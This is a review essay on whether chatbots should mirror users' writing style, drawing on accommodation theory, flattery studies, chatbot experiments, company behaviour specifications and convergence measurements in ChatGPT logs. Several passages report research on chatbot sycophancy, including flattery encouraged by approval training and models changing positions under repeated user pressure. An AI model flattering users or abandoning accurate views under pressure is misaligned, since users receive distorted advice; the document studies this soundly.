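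People can respond generously to flattery about themselves even in commercial messages. Medical Economics describes an experiment in which 55 students read an overly flattering piece of direct mail from a shop. They had an obvious reason to discount it, but they rated the shop higher after reading it, both when they had little time to think and when researchers asked them a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. Direct mail is a useful comparison for a chatbot because a company is behind it and the recipient has little reason to think the writer knows them.

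People can also recognise flattery as insincere and still be influenced by it. *Does insincere flattery work?*, a blog post, quotes the abstract of research in which people discounted compliments from marketers, but their initial favourable reaction persisted alongside the discounted one and had more influence on what followed. A user who calls a chatbot a flatterer in a survey may therefore still prefer to use it.

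People do not always respond so generously to flattery, however. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007) reports four experiments in which consumers in a retail setting reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted. Shoppers may be more guarded with a salesperson than people are when reading their mail. If so, how users react to a chatbot's mirroring will depend largely on whether the conversation feels like a sales pitch.

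### Which motive a user might attribute to a chatbot

Users may attribute the mirroring to helpfulness because most conversations with chatbots don't feel like sales pitches. The tenant asked a question and got an answer, and the chatbot asked for nothing in return. It has no visible stake in the tenant's good opinion, unlike an employee who praises the boss in the hope of a raise. The tenant also has the same reasons as any other target not to look for a hidden motive. The flattery experiment by Fogg and Nass suggests that people can be similarly generous toward a computer.

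A user could equally well consider the company's motive instead of the program's. The company does have a stake, because it sells subscriptions and a user who enjoys the conversation is more likely to renew. The salespeople in Taiwan who converged on their customers had much the same incentive. Some users will also have read that developers train chatbots on human approval, or that OpenAI withdrew updates it blamed for excessive flattery. These users can see the dependence that Jones described. But users won't necessarily object to a commercial motive, just as many people enjoy a good waiter's friendliness even though they know the waiter wants a tip.

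Other users may attribute no motive at all. People don't usually look for a motive when a phone suggests the next word in their usual style, and users who see a chatbot as a more elaborate version of this feature should neither credit it with goodwill nor penalize it for ingratiation. They might still like the casual reply because it is easy to read or resembles their own writing, so the older view about similarity could apply to them even if the attribution view doesn't.

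Approval training also makes these motives harder to separate. A user who knows about it might think the chatbot converges because its developers made it do so, which resembles the outside pressure in Simard and colleagues' experiment, and therefore give the chatbot no credit. The same user might also think the developers did this for profit and see the company's motive as selfish.

A user who has asked a chatbot to write casually already knows why it does, and has little reason to suspect a trick. The convergence may simply be useful, as a larger font would be, and is not evidence of whether the chatbot or the company behind it means well.

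### Three predictions for chatbots

If motive matters, users should like and trust a mirroring chatbot less when they can see that the mirroring is meant to win their approval, whether they attribute that motive to the program or to the company. An experimenter could tell half of a group of tenants that the company trains the chatbot on users' ratings and earns more when they return, and tell the other half something neutral about the company. Within each half, some tenants would get the casual reply and others the standard paragraph. The information about ratings might lower people's opinion of both replies, but it should lower their opinion of the casual reply more if motive matters, and not if people simply like similarity.

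The person the chatbot is addressing should also penalise it less for mirroring than an onlooker does. To test this, the tenant and a stranger who normally writes in much the same style could rate the same reply. Otherwise, the reply would resemble the tenant's writing more than the stranger's, and that similarity alone could explain a difference in ratings. If the prediction is right, researchers who ask people to judge other people's chats may overestimate how much mirroring bothers actual users. Raters in approval training who compare replies to a stranger's message are also onlookers, so they may reward flattery less than users who rate their own conversations.

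Finally, the penalty should be larger when several pleasing cues occur together. Copying the tenant's slang could be a habit, and praising the tenant's question could be politeness. A reply that does both and also agrees that the landlord is being ridiculous is harder to explain without a wish to please. Vonk's third experiment supports this, since a second piece of behaviour confirmed a suspicion that the first had only raised. Gordon's results are also consistent with it, as the effect size for combined tactics was 0.10, well below those for flattery or agreement alone. But the combined category also includes studies in which nobody told the participants which tactic to use, so the low figure may have another cause.

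A test of this prediction should keep the amount of style matching constant and add the praise and the agreement one at a time. Otherwise, tenants might like the chatbot less only because it copied too much of their style. The experimenter should also ask the tenants why they think the chatbot replied as it did. If they like it less but their view of its motive stays the same, something other than suspicion is putting them off.

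## The view that convergence has a best amount short of complete

A tenant could dislike a reply that copies too much of their writing, even without suspecting flattery. Some accommodation theorists would expect this because they think listeners welcome a speaker who partly adopts their way of speaking but turn against one who adopts it completely. Giles and Ogay write that people's expectations about the right amount of adjustment help them decide whether to continue or leave a conversation.

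Stopping short can mean matching only some features or moving only part of the way on each of them.

### The experiment with eight recordings

The best-known evidence comes from Giles and Smith's 1979 chapter, *Accommodation theory: Optimal levels of convergence*. As accommodation researchers usually describe the experiment, a Canadian speaker recorded eight versions of a message for listeners in England, one for each combination of converging or not converging on speech rate, content and pronunciation. Converging on content means fitting the message to what the listeners know, as a Canadian might by comparing a lake at home to an English county.

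According to the usual account, the English listeners liked convergence on any one of these features. They responded best when the speaker matched their pace and adapted the content but still sounded Canadian. When the speaker took on their pronunciation as well, they found it patronizing.

This fits the idea of a best amount, but the favourite version differed from the complete one only in pronunciation, so the listeners may have objected to an imitated accent rather than to the total amount of convergence. They approved of convergence on pronunciation alone, which counts against that reading but does not rule it out. A Canadian who only sounds English could have lived in England for years, while one who also adopts the listeners' pace and frame of reference is more obviously performing for them.

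The speaker also matched each feature either fully or not at all, so the experiment can't show how listeners would react to a half-English accent. Giles's *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, from the same year, still listed the "optimally-effective magnitudes and rates" of convergence among the questions for future research.

Giles and colleagues later cited the experiment among studies in which listeners judged similar speech more favourably than dissimilar speech, in this case as more effective communication. This is consistent with a best amount of convergence, since a speaker who matches two features is more similar to the listener than one who matches none. However, a reader who looks only at the rising part of the curve could easily take the same experiment as support for the older view.

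Bradac, Mulac and House (1988), as described by Giles and colleagues, had speakers shift their lexical diversity score from 0.92 to either 0.82 or 0.72. Both shifts counted as full convergence, but one was twice as large as the other. The distinction matters for chatbots because one that normally writes tidy prose has to change much more to match the tenant than to match a solicitor, so complete convergence on the tenant would be far more conspicuous.

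Speakers can also exaggerate features of the listener's speech, using them more than the listener does, which accommodation theorists call hyperconvergence. A chatbot would do this if it used more slang than its user did.

Gallois and Callan studied how closely people in Australia, including recent immigrants, matched the typical nonverbal behaviour of Anglo-Australians. According to Giles and colleagues, those who matched it well received moderately favourable ratings for qualities such as kindness and friendliness. The highest ratings went to people who departed from it in ways that most listeners find pleasant, by smiling and gazing more and speaking more softly. This is decent evidence that listeners like some differences more than sameness, although it doesn't show that they prefer partial matching.

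### Why there should be a limit

A complete match is hard to produce by accident. Two people who talk at the same pace may have fallen into it without trying, but a chatbot that drops the same apostrophes as the tenant and also writes "ngl" appears to be doing an impression. The tenant may take this as mockery or calculation. Giles tells of an English politician who switched from his Rolls-Royce to a Mini before entering his constituency, which presumably helped him only with voters who didn't know about the Rolls-Royce.

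Listeners may be wary of a complete match even when the speaker has honest reasons for it. Giles and Ogay cite Preston's 1981 finding that people often distrust foreigners who speak their language with native fluency, and see the fluency as controlling.

Complete convergence can make a chatbot less useful as an adviser, even to a user who is sure of its good intentions. This reason for a limit doesn't depend on suspicion, so it distinguishes the idea of a best amount from the view that listeners judge the motive. The tenant is asking because the chatbot may have information the tenant lacks, and some of that information is vocabulary. If the landlord's next letter mentions "fair wear and tear", a tenant who has met the phrase will be better prepared than one whose adviser used only words the tenant had already used.

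People also have expectations about how an expert should sound. Giles and Ogay note that if a professor switches to colloquial language with students, the students might find this suspicious, inappropriate or even condescending. *Chatbots language design* (2021) makes a similar point about machines, reviewing research in which failing to convey expertise through language damages credibility.

These expectations differ between groups, and speakers can misjudge them. Giles and Ogay recall that one of them wore casual clothes to a meeting of heads of physical science departments, where people in dark suits looked at him aghast. The following week he wore a suit to the equivalent meeting for the social sciences, where everyone else was in sweaters and jeans. A similar problem arises with chatbots, since some users want legal information to sound official and others find official language off-putting.

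### Warmth and competence

Psychologists who study stereotypes distinguish warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) from competence (how able they seem). Convergence could easily make a chatbot seem warmer but less competent. The tenant might find the casual reply kinder than the standard paragraph but less likely to be right about the law.

Giles reports that listeners in the 1973 Canadian experiment thought the French-Canadian speaker most considerate when he struggled through his description in nonfluent English. Being considerate is a matter of warmth, so a listener could think him very considerate and still not want to take complicated instructions from him in English.

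Speakers often seem more competent when they sound like an authority than when they sound like the listener. Giles writes that people in Britain, including those with regional accents, rated speakers with a standard accent as more intelligent, self-confident and determined than speakers with regional accents. He and Kathryn Farrar tested whether this affected behaviour. A woman who could speak naturally in both a standard and a mild London accent called on housewives on a lower-middle-class estate in the London region and asked them to fill in a questionnaire about inflation. She used the same words with everyone. The housewives she addressed in the standard accent wrote 49 percent more than those she addressed in the London accent.

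Many of these women probably sounded more like the interviewer when she used a London accent, so she seems to have got more help when she sounded less like them. They may have been deferring to her status rather than judging her competence, and the study took place in 1970s England. The result is still a problem for the view that more similarity always brings more cooperation.

Professional interviewers' ratings of students who matched their pace suggest that convergence doesn't always make a speaker seem less competent. Pace probably reveals little about what a person knows, while vocabulary and grammar seem to reveal a good deal. If so, matching the length of the tenant's message should hardly reduce how competent a chatbot seems, but copying the tenant's spelling should reduce it more.

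*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which competent-sounding chatbots gained more acceptance and warm ones did not, although people saw less risk in the warm ones. It also cites work by Takayanagi and colleagues, who found that users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was objectively worse. A chatbot that seems warm can therefore win more trust than its advice deserves, and users may most trust a chatbot that converges more than is good for them.

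Judgements of warmth and competence are also linked. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a model's warmth and competence separately, setting each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased ratings of competence by about 2.5 points and ratings of warmth by about 1.1. A chatbot that copies the tenant so closely that it seems incompetent might therefore lose some of the warmth that the copying was meant to add.

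### An illustration of a best amount

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a gain and a loss can produce a best amount. Let c be the fraction of the way the chatbot moves from its usual style to the tenant's, so that 0 is maintenance and 1 is a complete match. Suppose the gain is 8c, so each step toward the tenant's style pleases the tenant as much as the step before it. Suppose the loss is 5c², which is tiny at first, when the tenant hardly notices the matching, and grows faster as the resemblance becomes conspicuous.

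The overall value is then 8c − 5c². As c increases, the gain grows at a rate of 8 and the loss at a rate of 10c. The chatbot should keep converging until the two rates are equal, at c = 0.8.

That might describe a casual chat. When the tenant wants legal advice, sounding like the tenant hurts the chatbot's apparent competence more, so suppose the loss doubles to 10c² while the gain stays the same. The gain and loss now grow at the same rate when 8 = 20c, so the best amount falls to 0.4.

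| Share of the distance covered | Value in a casual chat (8c − 5c²) | Value when giving legal advice (8c − 10c²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

In the casual chat, complete convergence is only slightly worse than the best amount. An experiment comparing the two would need many participants to detect the difference, and a designer might reasonably ignore it. In the legal case, converging 80 percent of the way is no better than not converging at all, and converging completely is clearly worse.

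Convergence can have a cost and still be best when complete. If the cost in the casual chat were 3c², the gain would still be growing faster than the cost at c = 1, and the chatbot should match the tenant completely. Someone who holds this view has to show that the last steps toward a complete match add more cost than gain, and pointing out that some users find mirroring odd isn't enough.

The calculation also shows why researchers should measure warmth and competence separately. If the gain is all in warmth and the loss all in competence, warmth rises steadily with convergence while competence falls steadily. A peak at an intermediate amount appears only when the tenant weighs the two together, for example in deciding whether to use the chatbot again. An experimenter who asked only how friendly the chatbot was would conclude that more convergence is always better.

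### Experiments with chatbots

Most of the relevant chatbot experiments compare a chatbot that adapts its style with one that doesn't. In *Talk to me on my level* (2021), Spillner and Wenig tested a chatbot that imitated alignment, people's habit of picking up a partner's words, sentence structures and general style. In their online study of 75 people, alignment reduced frustration and made the task feel like less work. This supports some convergence over none, at least for practical tasks, but comparing an adaptive chatbot with a non-adaptive one can't show whether partial convergence works better than complete convergence.

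Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, got the opposite result with a companion chatbot. They had 162 American adults chat with it for ten minutes. For about half of them, the chatbot followed a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, before each reply, software analysed the person's last five messages, mainly for small grammatical words, and instructed the chatbot to adopt a similar tone. The people given the fixed style found the chatbot more satisfying and more personal than the others did. They even rated it as more adaptive, by 4.14 to 3.74 on a five-point scale.

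Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot may have over-accommodated, meaning that it converged past the best amount. Their measurements don't fit this well. They scored how similar each chatbot's use of grammatical words was to the user's, and the averages for the two versions did not differ significantly, although similarity declined over the conversation with the fixed style and held up better with the adaptive one. People are therefore very unlikely to have been reacting to much more matching, at least in these words.

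Their other explanation, that the chatbot seemed incoherent because its style changed between replies, is more plausible, although they didn't test it directly. If this is right, a chatbot that moves a little toward the tenant's style and stays there might do better than one that keeps readjusting, even if both match the tenant equally well on average. Researchers would then need to test the amount of convergence separately from how fast it changes.

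An experimenter needs at least three levels of matching, and preferably more, to find a peak, and none of these studies of style matching had that many. The experiment on warmth and competence used three levels, but it varied the model's warmth rather than how closely the model matched the user. Ratings rose at both steps, but by less at the second. Going from minimal to medium warmth raised ratings of the model's warmth by 1.75 points, and going from medium to maximal raised them by another 1.08. For competence, the second step added only about 0.5. If the gains from style matching flatten in the same way, the best amount will be lower than a steady gain would imply, but flattening alone would never make a complete match worse than a partial one.

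Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, took a balanced position or opposed them. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 5.49 for the balanced one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The first two each differed significantly from the opposing chatbot, but not from each other. The balanced chatbot's higher average would be expected if agreement also had a best amount, but with about 28 people in each group, its lead of 0.32 over the reinforcing chatbot could easily be due to chance.

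Even if trust had a clear peak, a designer could not tell from it how much a chatbot should agree with its users. The tenant with the painted wall is partly right, so a balanced reply would also be accurate, but a tenant who was entirely right would be better served by simple agreement.

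## The view that a speaker should sometimes keep its own way of talking

On the fourth view, speakers often have good reasons to keep their own way of talking (maintenance) or to move away from the listener's (divergence), and neither is simply a failure to converge. If convergence has a best amount, that amount may sometimes be zero. A speaker might even do better to diverge, as when an adviser answers a shouting tenant quietly.

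The idea that people like those who resemble them doesn't explain why a speaker should sometimes keep its own way of talking. Gallois and colleagues point out that if people converge to be liked, those who diverge would seem to want to be disliked, or at least not to mind it. This is occasionally true. Dragojevic and colleagues describe a study by Putnam and Street in which interviewees told to act dislikeable moved away from their interviewers' way of speaking.

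Most people who keep their accents do so without meaning to annoy anyone, and Giles drew on the psychologist Henri Tajfel to explain why. Tajfel thought that people take satisfaction in belonging to groups that compare well with others, and look for ways in which their own group does. For many people, language is one of those ways. A Welsh speaker who broadens their accent in front of an English person is emphasizing a difference they value.

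### The Welsh and Belgian experiments

Bourhis and Giles (1977), in *The language of intergroup distinctiveness*, tested this idea on Welsh people who were learning Welsh and cared a good deal about their nationality. During a weekly class in a language laboratory, the learners agreed to help with a survey on methods of learning a second language. Each sat in a separate booth while a man with a very English accent asked the questions in English. He asked one emotionally neutral question, and in a later one he challenged their reasons for learning "a dying language with a dismal future".

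The learners answered the challenge in broader Welsh accents than they had used for the neutral question, and some added Welsh words and phrases. According to Giles and colleagues, one woman was silent for a while and then gently conjugated a rather rude verb into the microphone. Only about a quarter of Welsh people could speak Welsh at the time, and the learners were still studying it, so an accent in English was probably the easiest way for them to sound Welsh.

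Bourhis and Giles compared the learners' answers with the same people's earlier ones, so differences between individuals can't explain the change. Anger might explain it, since people may slip into a broader accent when they are upset, without thinking about their nationality. But the Welsh words are evidence against this explanation, as is Giles's report that the learners had stressed their Welshness in what they said even when they answered the neutral question.

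The participants were also unusually committed. Dragojevic and colleagues describe a later study by Giles and Johnson in which Welsh people who identified strongly with their group diverged from a threatening English speaker even when they thought the group was weak in status, numbers and institutional support. Those whose identification was moderate diverged only if they thought the group was strong.

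*Psycholinguistic distinctiveness* (Bourhis, Giles and colleagues, 1979) reports a similar experiment in Belgium, where speakers could switch languages as well as change their accent. The participants were Flemish students who also spoke English and French. Flemish and French-speaking students often talked to each other in English because it favoured neither side. The speaker in the experiment also used English, but his accent showed that he was a French-speaking Belgian.

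When the speaker asked a question that demeaned the Flemish, the students rated him as sounding more French than when he asked a neutral one, and said they felt more Flemish. The researchers secretly recorded them muttering and whispering their disapproval while he was still talking. Half of the students switched to Flemish in their replies, usually after starting in English. They did this only when the experimenter had emphasized which group each side belonged to and the students had known from the start that the speaker opposed Flemish aims for their language.

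In a follow-up, the speaker switched to French for the threatening question, and nearly all the students immediately answered in Flemish. This result is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because the speaker had already abandoned the neutral language for his own. The students may have been returning a discourtesy as much as asserting an identity. The original experiment is better evidence about identity, and it also shows that an insult alone was not enough to make people give up a shared language.

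People sometimes keep to their own language without meaning any insult. Dragojevic and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Bourhis in which a woman asked bilingual pedestrians in Montreal for directions. When she asked in French, nearly half of the English speakers answered in English. Some of them may have lacked confidence in their French, but Bourhis has argued that in such settings keeping to one's own language can be a deliberate and even effortful way to preserve a group identity. Governments can do this too, and Giles recalls the Arab nations issuing a communiqué about oil in Arabic after always using English before.

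Speakers can also have a reason for maintenance that doesn't depend on a group. Hart, Carlson and Eadie used the term "Noble Selves" for people who think it wrong to depart from what they regard as their real selves. Giles and colleagues expect such people to talk in much the same way to everyone. This was a prediction, not a finding, but it matters for chatbots because it separates having a stable character from belonging to a group.

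### Uses that involve no hostility

Someone who answers an angry caller calmly is diverging, and usually hopes the caller will follow. Dragojevic and colleagues give the example of a person who slows down to get someone who talks too fast to slow down too. The tactic works only if the other person converges. A chatbot might do the same with a tenant who writes in capitals that the landlord is a thief for making a deduction. A short, calm reply that explains how to dispute the deduction might calm the tenant, and the explanation would be useful even if the tenant stayed angry.

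Professionals have a different reason to keep their register, which is that they and the other person have different roles in the conversation. A job applicant who copied everything about the interviewer's way of talking would end up asking questions instead of answering them. Giles expects an applicant who converges on the interviewer's accent to make a poor impression if they don't also keep to the applicant's role. According to Gallois and colleagues, a 1984 study of job interviews by Ball and colleagues found that listeners judged speakers by whether they followed the norms for the occasion, and that convergence and divergence did not matter in themselves.

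The tenant and the chatbot also have different roles, since the tenant is complaining and the chatbot is advising. If the chatbot joined in the complaint, the conversation might be friendlier, but nobody would be giving advice. This is a reason to keep some of the adviser's manner, such as stating conditions and exceptions. It is a weaker reason to keep the adviser's vocabulary, because a good solicitor can explain the law in ordinary words and still sound like a solicitor.

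Speakers can also keep or exaggerate their own style to show that they are outsiders who may not know the local customs, as the bilingual speakers with exaggerated foreign accents do. A chatbot could have a similar reason to keep its own style, because the rules on deposits differ from place to place and it may not know where the tenant lives. If it adopted the tenant's regional expressions, the tenant might assume that it knew the local law. A neutral style doesn't encourage that assumption, but stating which country's law the answer relies on would be much clearer.

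### Why maintenance can seem cold

Listeners often miss these reasons. Dragojevic and colleagues write that people tend to see both divergence and maintenance as insulting, impolite or hostile. When a person speaks as they always do, the listener has to guess why.

An American friend of Giles's found that people's reactions to his English depended on why they thought he was speaking it. He lived in Montreal, spoke little French, and at first kept his American number plates. Attendants at French-speaking garages treated him kindly when he asked for petrol in English, because they took him for a visitor. After a few months he had to change to Quebec plates, and the same attendants then regarded his English as an insult, because they took him for an English Canadian who was refusing to speak French.

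The attendants excused his English as long as circumstances seemed to explain it, as attribution theory predicts. Gallois and colleagues add that listeners may even approve of maintenance if they think the speaker means it as a helpful reminder that this isn't the speaker's first language. People also tend to overestimate how much others' behavior comes from their character or intentions and underestimate the effect of circumstances, which should make listeners judge maintenance too harshly.

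By this reasoning, divergence is hard to excuse in a chatbot. One proposition in the 1987 version of the theory is that listeners dislike divergence more when they think the speaker had a choice. A chatbot can write in almost any style, and many users know this because they have asked one for a limerick or a letter written like a pirate. An upset tenant who gets the standard paragraph can't assume that the chatbot was incapable of a warmer reply.

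Speakers can keep their own language and still be warm. Gasiorek, Van de Poel and Blockmans found that doctors in a multilingual hospital who couldn't speak a patient's language used gestures and a translation tool, and paid more attention to the social side of the conversation. A chatbot could keep its professional prose but begin by acknowledging that losing a deposit is stressful. Matching the listener's language can also be cold. In Catalonia, Woolard observed that Castilian speakers who tried speaking Catalan received answers in Castilian, which matched their own language but reserved Catalan for people who already belonged to the group.

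### What the companies have written

Companies that make chatbots have to decide which parts of a reply should change with the user. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that in the February 2025 version, OpenAI wanted its models to take clear stances on matters such as disinformation and to give firm feedback on users' ideas instead of praise. That version also included a rule that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

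Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting, and to take on another voice when someone has a legitimate reason to ask for one. It compares Claude to an actor who keeps the same values and personality from part to part. Anthropic also wants Claude generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions, so Claude may hold a steady view without stating it.

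Both companies therefore accept a good deal of style convergence and try to limit opinion convergence. Under either document, the tenant could get a reply in lower case, but not a false claim that the landlord must return the whole deposit. The documents differ more on what should stay constant. OpenAI's rule about phrasing concerns the content of answers, and anyone can test whether a chatbot follows it by asking the same question in a cheerful and a furious tone and comparing the facts. Anthropic's standard of a constant personality is broader, but it is harder to say what would breach it.

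OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Model Spec. In its March 2026 results, overall compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. This suggests a real improvement after GPT-4o, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. The figures also cover the whole Model Spec, so a model could score well overall and still give in too easily when a user disagrees with it.

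OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does. Publishing the chatbot's rules could also help with this, since a tenant who knows that it uses the same restrained style with everyone has less reason to take it personally. But few tenants will read such a long document, and a short explanation in the chat would probably help more.

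Since 2025, OpenAI has also let ChatGPT users choose among personalities, which have included a professional, a friendly and a cynical one. These settings make convergence harder to distinguish from maintenance. A tenant who picks the friendly personality has adapted the chatbot to their taste, but it should then stay friendly whether they write in slang or in legal prose. In the theory's terms, the chatbot is maintaining a style that the user chose. The choice shouldn't change the facts, so it would be a fault if the cynical personality gave a different account of deposit law.

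### Whether a chatbot's style and views last

A rule that a chatbot should keep its own way of talking is of little use if the chatbot drifts during a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave language models personas and kept the dialogues going for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their personas, and their replies became more like those of the same models with no persona. This is a failure of maintenance but not convergence on the user, because the models were returning to their own defaults. If selectable personalities behave in the same way, a user who chose a friendly one may find its replies gradually returning to the chatbot's default style.

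A chatbot's default manner isn't entirely stable either. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used the internal activity of three open models to measure how far each had moved from its usual assistant character. The models stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Another model simulated the user, so real conversations may go differently. Still, the result complicates the case for maintenance, because a calm and steady manner is most valuable to a user in distress, and these models were less likely to keep it in that situation.

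A chatbot's views can shift separately from its style. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) pressed 17 models over several turns and recorded how soon and how often each changed its position. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted the pressure better. A test with only one objection can make a chatbot's views seem firmer than they are, because it would miss a model that gives way on the fourth. The MIT and Penn State study of stored user details points to a slower drift toward agreement.

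A chatbot should sometimes change its answer, for example if the tenant produces a clause in the lease that forbids any deduction for paint. A change is a problem when it follows from the tenant's annoyance or persistence and not from a new reason. A study that counts every reversal as instability will penalize justified changes too, so researchers have to make sure that the pressure they apply contains no good arguments.

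### Whether a chatbot has an identity to assert

A critic could fairly object that none of the research on Welsh or Flemish speakers applies to a chatbot. The Welsh learners valued their nationality, and someone had just insulted it. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so describing its standard paragraph as "asserting an identity" would be a figure of speech.

Tajfel (1978), in *The Social Psychology of Minorities*, makes this objection more precise by distinguishing people who merely share a characteristic from people who feel that they belong together. People who use a certain kind of toothpaste are only a collection of individuals. Pakistanis in Britain may easily become a minority in his sense, partly because others draw conclusions about all of them from their membership in the group. Copies of a chatbot have far more in common than people who use the same toothpaste, but there is no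 good evidence that they feel they belong to any group.

Tajfel also thought that a group can form because outsiders set people apart. He had read essays by West Indian students who expected Britain to accept them as its own, and who came to feel a new, shared black identity only after people there treated them as different. Users treat chatbots as a distinct category, and many think they can recognize how "an AI" writes. But in Tajfel's account, outside treatment matters because the people treated this way become aware of it and come to share a feeling about it. If chatbots lack that awareness, the category exists only for the users.

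Giles and Gardikiotis ask whether people accommodate to machines because they see them as members of the same social group. A user who sees a chatbot that way might take its formal prose as a snub, while one who sees it as an outsider might find the same prose proper. Neither reaction depends on whether the chatbot has an identity, so the half of the theory about how listeners react to speech may still apply.

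A chatbot's steady style could also express the identity of the company that makes it. Anthropic and OpenAI have identities, and commercial reasons to give their products a recognizable voice, much as a bank has when it gives its telephone staff a script. This may well describe part of what happens, but it is a poor argument for maintenance, since a user gains little from a company's wish to sound distinctive.

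A better argument for maintenance doesn't rely on identity, so it applies even if the chatbot values nothing and has no self to be true to. Suppose the tenant shares the flat with a friend, and they separately ask the chatbot about the deposit, one angrily and one politely. If it gives both the same account of the law, they can compare notes and plan what to say to the landlord. If its account changes with each person's mood, its answers mostly reflect how they already felt.

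The argument is much stronger for views than for style. The friends lose nothing if the chatbot explains the law to one of them in slang and to the other in formal English. A consistent style needs a different justification, either that it calms an angry user or that it keeps a reply from implying local knowledge the chatbot lacks. Those reasons may not apply in an ordinary conversation about a painted wall, and then nobody benefits if the chatbot insists on its own style.

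## How convergence between a chatbot and a user is measured, and how much is found

Researchers have mostly measured convergence by counting function words, the small grammatical words, such as prepositions, that turn up in nearly every conversation. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) points out that people can't easily say how many prepositions they used in the sentence they just spoke. It also describes an experiment in which a caller asked shopkeepers, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock", so they seem to have picked up the caller's preposition.

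### Similarity between two texts

Language style matching (LSM) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two people's rates of function words are. Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, give the formula for one class of words, such as pronouns:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

Here a is the share of one person's words that belong to the class, and b is the same share for the other person. The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero when neither person uses any words from the class. Researchers then average the scores for several classes.

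Suppose personal pronouns make up 12 percent of a user's words and 6 percent of a chatbot's. The difference is 6 and the sum is 18, so the score is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67. The score rises to 1 if the chatbot then moves to 12 percent, if the user drops to 6 percent, or if both move to 9 percent, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot, the user or both converged. If both had used 12 percent from the start, they would also score 1, without any convergence.

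The score is also unreliable for short messages. The tenant's question has 18 words, four of which are personal pronouns ("my", "he", "my" and "i"). The casual reply that begins "ugh, annoying" also has 18 words but only one personal pronoun, so it scores 0.4 for that class. It scores 0 for articles because it contains one and the tenant used none. For negations it scores 1, provided the word list includes "cant" without its apostrophe, but the stiff reply about "the reasonable cost of reinstatement" scores 0.91. The casual reply sounds like the tenant mostly because of its lower-case letters and words like "prob", which LSM doesn't measure.

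### Who follows whom

To find out who moved, researchers need a measure that gives each speaker a separate score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used one from *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011), a study of Twitter that distinguishes conversations where both people accommodate from those where only one does. For a feature such as negation, the score is:

P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

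Suppose a user and a chatbot have 100 exchanges, and 40 of the user's messages contain a negation. The chatbot uses a negation in 30 of its 40 replies to those messages, or 75 percent. It also uses one in 18 of its 60 other replies, which makes 48 out of 100 overall. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 0.75 − 0.48, or 0.27. To score the user, a researcher repeats the calculation with the chatbot's messages and the user's replies. If the user writes a negation 30 percent of the time after the chatbot has used one and 25 percent of the time overall, the user's score is 0.05, and the chatbot follows the user much more than the user follows the chatbot.

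A negative score indicates divergence. A score of zero means the other person's use of the feature made no difference, as expected with maintenance.

An ordinary correlation would also count a reply as a mismatch if it contained a feature that the message lacked. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee think this is too strict. The question "What?" contains no article, for example, but a reply with one is hardly a failure to accommodate.

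By this measure, characters in about 220,000 exchanges from 617 film scripts converged on one another in all nine classes of function words tested. Twitter users converged more than film characters in every class. Scriptwriters don't receive the approval that their characters might win by converging. A positive score can therefore come from a writer's sense of how conversation sounds, and it doesn't show that the writer was trying to please anyone.

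### ChatGPT logs in eight languages

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Terra Blevins applied the same measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese).

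Blevins measured convergence on function words and on the 100 most frequent nouns in each language. Where possible, Blevins chose nouns with at least one synonym, so that there was an alternative to repeating the user's noun. For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu collection contains online chats where people get technical help with a computer operating system.

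| Feature (English) | ChatGPT | Its users | DailyDialog | Ubuntu, people seeking help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |

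ChatGPT's average of 0.068 means it was 6.8 percentage points more likely to use a class of function word when the user's message contained that class than it was in general. Its users' average was about half that, close to the averages for people talking to people. For nouns, ChatGPT's score was more than three times that of its users.

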